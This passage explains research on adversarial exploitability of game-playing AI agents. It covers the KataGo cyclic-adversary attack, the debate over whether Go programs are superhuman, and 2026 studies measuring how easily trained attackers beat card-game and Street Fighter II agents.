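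The attacker also benefits because the victim is frozen. A person who lost a large ring of stones twice in the same way would start to watch for it, but a released KataGo network doesn't learn from the games it plays. This can't be the whole explanation, because adversaries also beat engines that had trained on earlier attacks. We would expect those defeats if an engine has many weak spots and each round of training fixes only some of them, but the defeats don't prove that every future engine will have a weak spot that a weak player can use.

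### Whether KataGo counts as superhuman

The LessWrong post that Wu commented on argues that probably no Go program is superhuman, because strong amateurs can beat the best ones. The post originally used the word "solved", but commenters objected that a game is solved only when its result under perfect play is known, and the author agreed to change the title.

One commenter also called the original framing misleading because people were only carrying out a strategy that another program had discovered with 7% to 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The post's author replied that chess players routinely prepare with computers. A player who uses a computer to find a flaw in one of Magnus Carlsen's favourite openings and then beats him with it has still won, because players win by knowing things their opponents don't, wherever they learned them.

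The commenter answered that preparing for Carlsen by querying a perfect simulation of him millions of times would be a borderline case. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* does not accept this, because nobody can memorise millions of games. The computer has to supply something short enough to remember and general enough to use in new positions, which a human trainer would call a strategy.

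The same commenter also suggested that only KataGo might have the weakness, but withdrew the objection when Wang's team pointed out that the cyclic-adversary had also won games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The team noted that even a 3.5% win rate against the world's top-ranked human would put a player in the world's top 250.

Wang and colleagues call KataGo superhuman and the post does not, largely because the word can refer to two different measures. Let D be a pool of opponents, and let σ be an opponent's strategy. A player with strategy π has

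$$\text{average strength} = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim D}\big[u(\pi, \sigma)\big], \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

Ratings estimate a player's average result against a pool of opponents. Its worst-case result is the negative of its exploitability when the value of the game is 0. A player can improve its average for years without improving its worst case if the pool lacks opponents who would exploit its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues had expected average and worst-case results to be more closely linked in Go than elsewhere, because a Go program's ordinary opponents are already trying to beat it.

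KataGo is superhuman by the first measure, in the sense that it beats people who rely on playing good Go. The versions that researchers attacked do very badly by the second measure, and the post is right that a prepared human can beat them consistently. Calling KataGo superhuman is therefore wrong if it means that no human can win.

Neither side can show that people do better than KataGo in the worst case, because no one can hold a professional's play fixed and train an adversary against it for a million games. The post's author doubts that Carlsen has any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit. That is plausible but untested. The evidence shows only that people easily avoid this particular trap.

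### Strength and exploitability in other games

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the gap between average strength and exploitability is not peculiar to Go.

In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) studied Legends of Code and Magic, a two-player card game designed for AI competitions. The reigning champion, ByteRL, plays without search. Rubin built an agent that samples the cards its opponent might hold, simulates possible turns and one reply, and chooses the turn with the best average outcome. Rubin tested each agent by freezing it and training an attacker against it for 250 rounds of reinforcement learning.

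| Defender | Trained attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| ByteRL | 90.1% |
| Search with 16 samples | 61.9% |
| Search with 64 samples | 69.3% |

In matches against ByteRL, the search agent used 64 samples. It won 50.5% of games when it treated all the available cards as equally likely to be in its opponent's deck, and 56.6% when it estimated the deck from the choices of the competition's runner-up. Although the two agents were closely matched in these games, the trained attacker's win rate was 28 percentage points lower against the search agent with 16 samples than against ByteRL. Exploitability was at least 0.24 for this search agent and at least 0.80 for ByteRL.

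Rubin trained only one attacker per defender, so some of these differences could be due to chance, especially the smaller one between the two search agents. The search agents also knew their opponent's deck in the attack tests but not in these matches, so the two tests did not use exactly the same agents. The results show a difference between how well agents play in matches and how well they resist attack, but they do not show a full loop like the one in Go, because Rubin did not test whether the attackers were weak players in general.

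In a Princeton doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) trained agents to play the fighting game Street Fighter II using five methods. In the simplest, independent learning, each player trains against the current version of the other. In a two-timescale variant, one player learns much more slowly than the other. The remaining three methods train agents against a population of opponents. Fictitious self-play samples all earlier versions equally, policy-space response oracles (PSRO) weight them by an equilibrium calculation, and league training includes agents trained to exploit the main ones. Wang and colleagues had suggested PSRO and league training as possible ways to make Go programs more robust.

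Ding then froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The table lists the exploiter's win rates, averaged over three runs, separately for agents playing on the left and right of the screen.

| Training method | Elo rating, left / right | Exploiter's win rate, left / right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
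| Two-timescale learning | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The exploiters beat every agent. The left-side league agent is rated about 600 points above the one from fictitious self-play, a lead that would normally mean winning about 97% of games, yet its exploiter won 94% of the time. An agent that had trained only against the game's built-in opponent did slightly worse than most, losing 99% of games on both sides. Ding concludes that training against other learning agents can help, but that the resulting agents are still far from unexploitable.

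The theoretical guarantee for fictitious self-play applies to the average of all the strategies a player has used. Ding tested the single highest-rated agent, so the result does not contradict the theory. In rock-paper-scissors, the average strategy over 99 rounds is almost impossible to exploit, but a player who always makes the same move loses every time to the right reply.

Loops are also more likely in Street Fighter than in Go, because both players act at the same time. The agents were not especially strong either, and the game's built-in opponent beat most of them. Human testers could beat the agents fairly consistently without a trained exploiter, by staying in a defensive posture and using well-timed low kicks.
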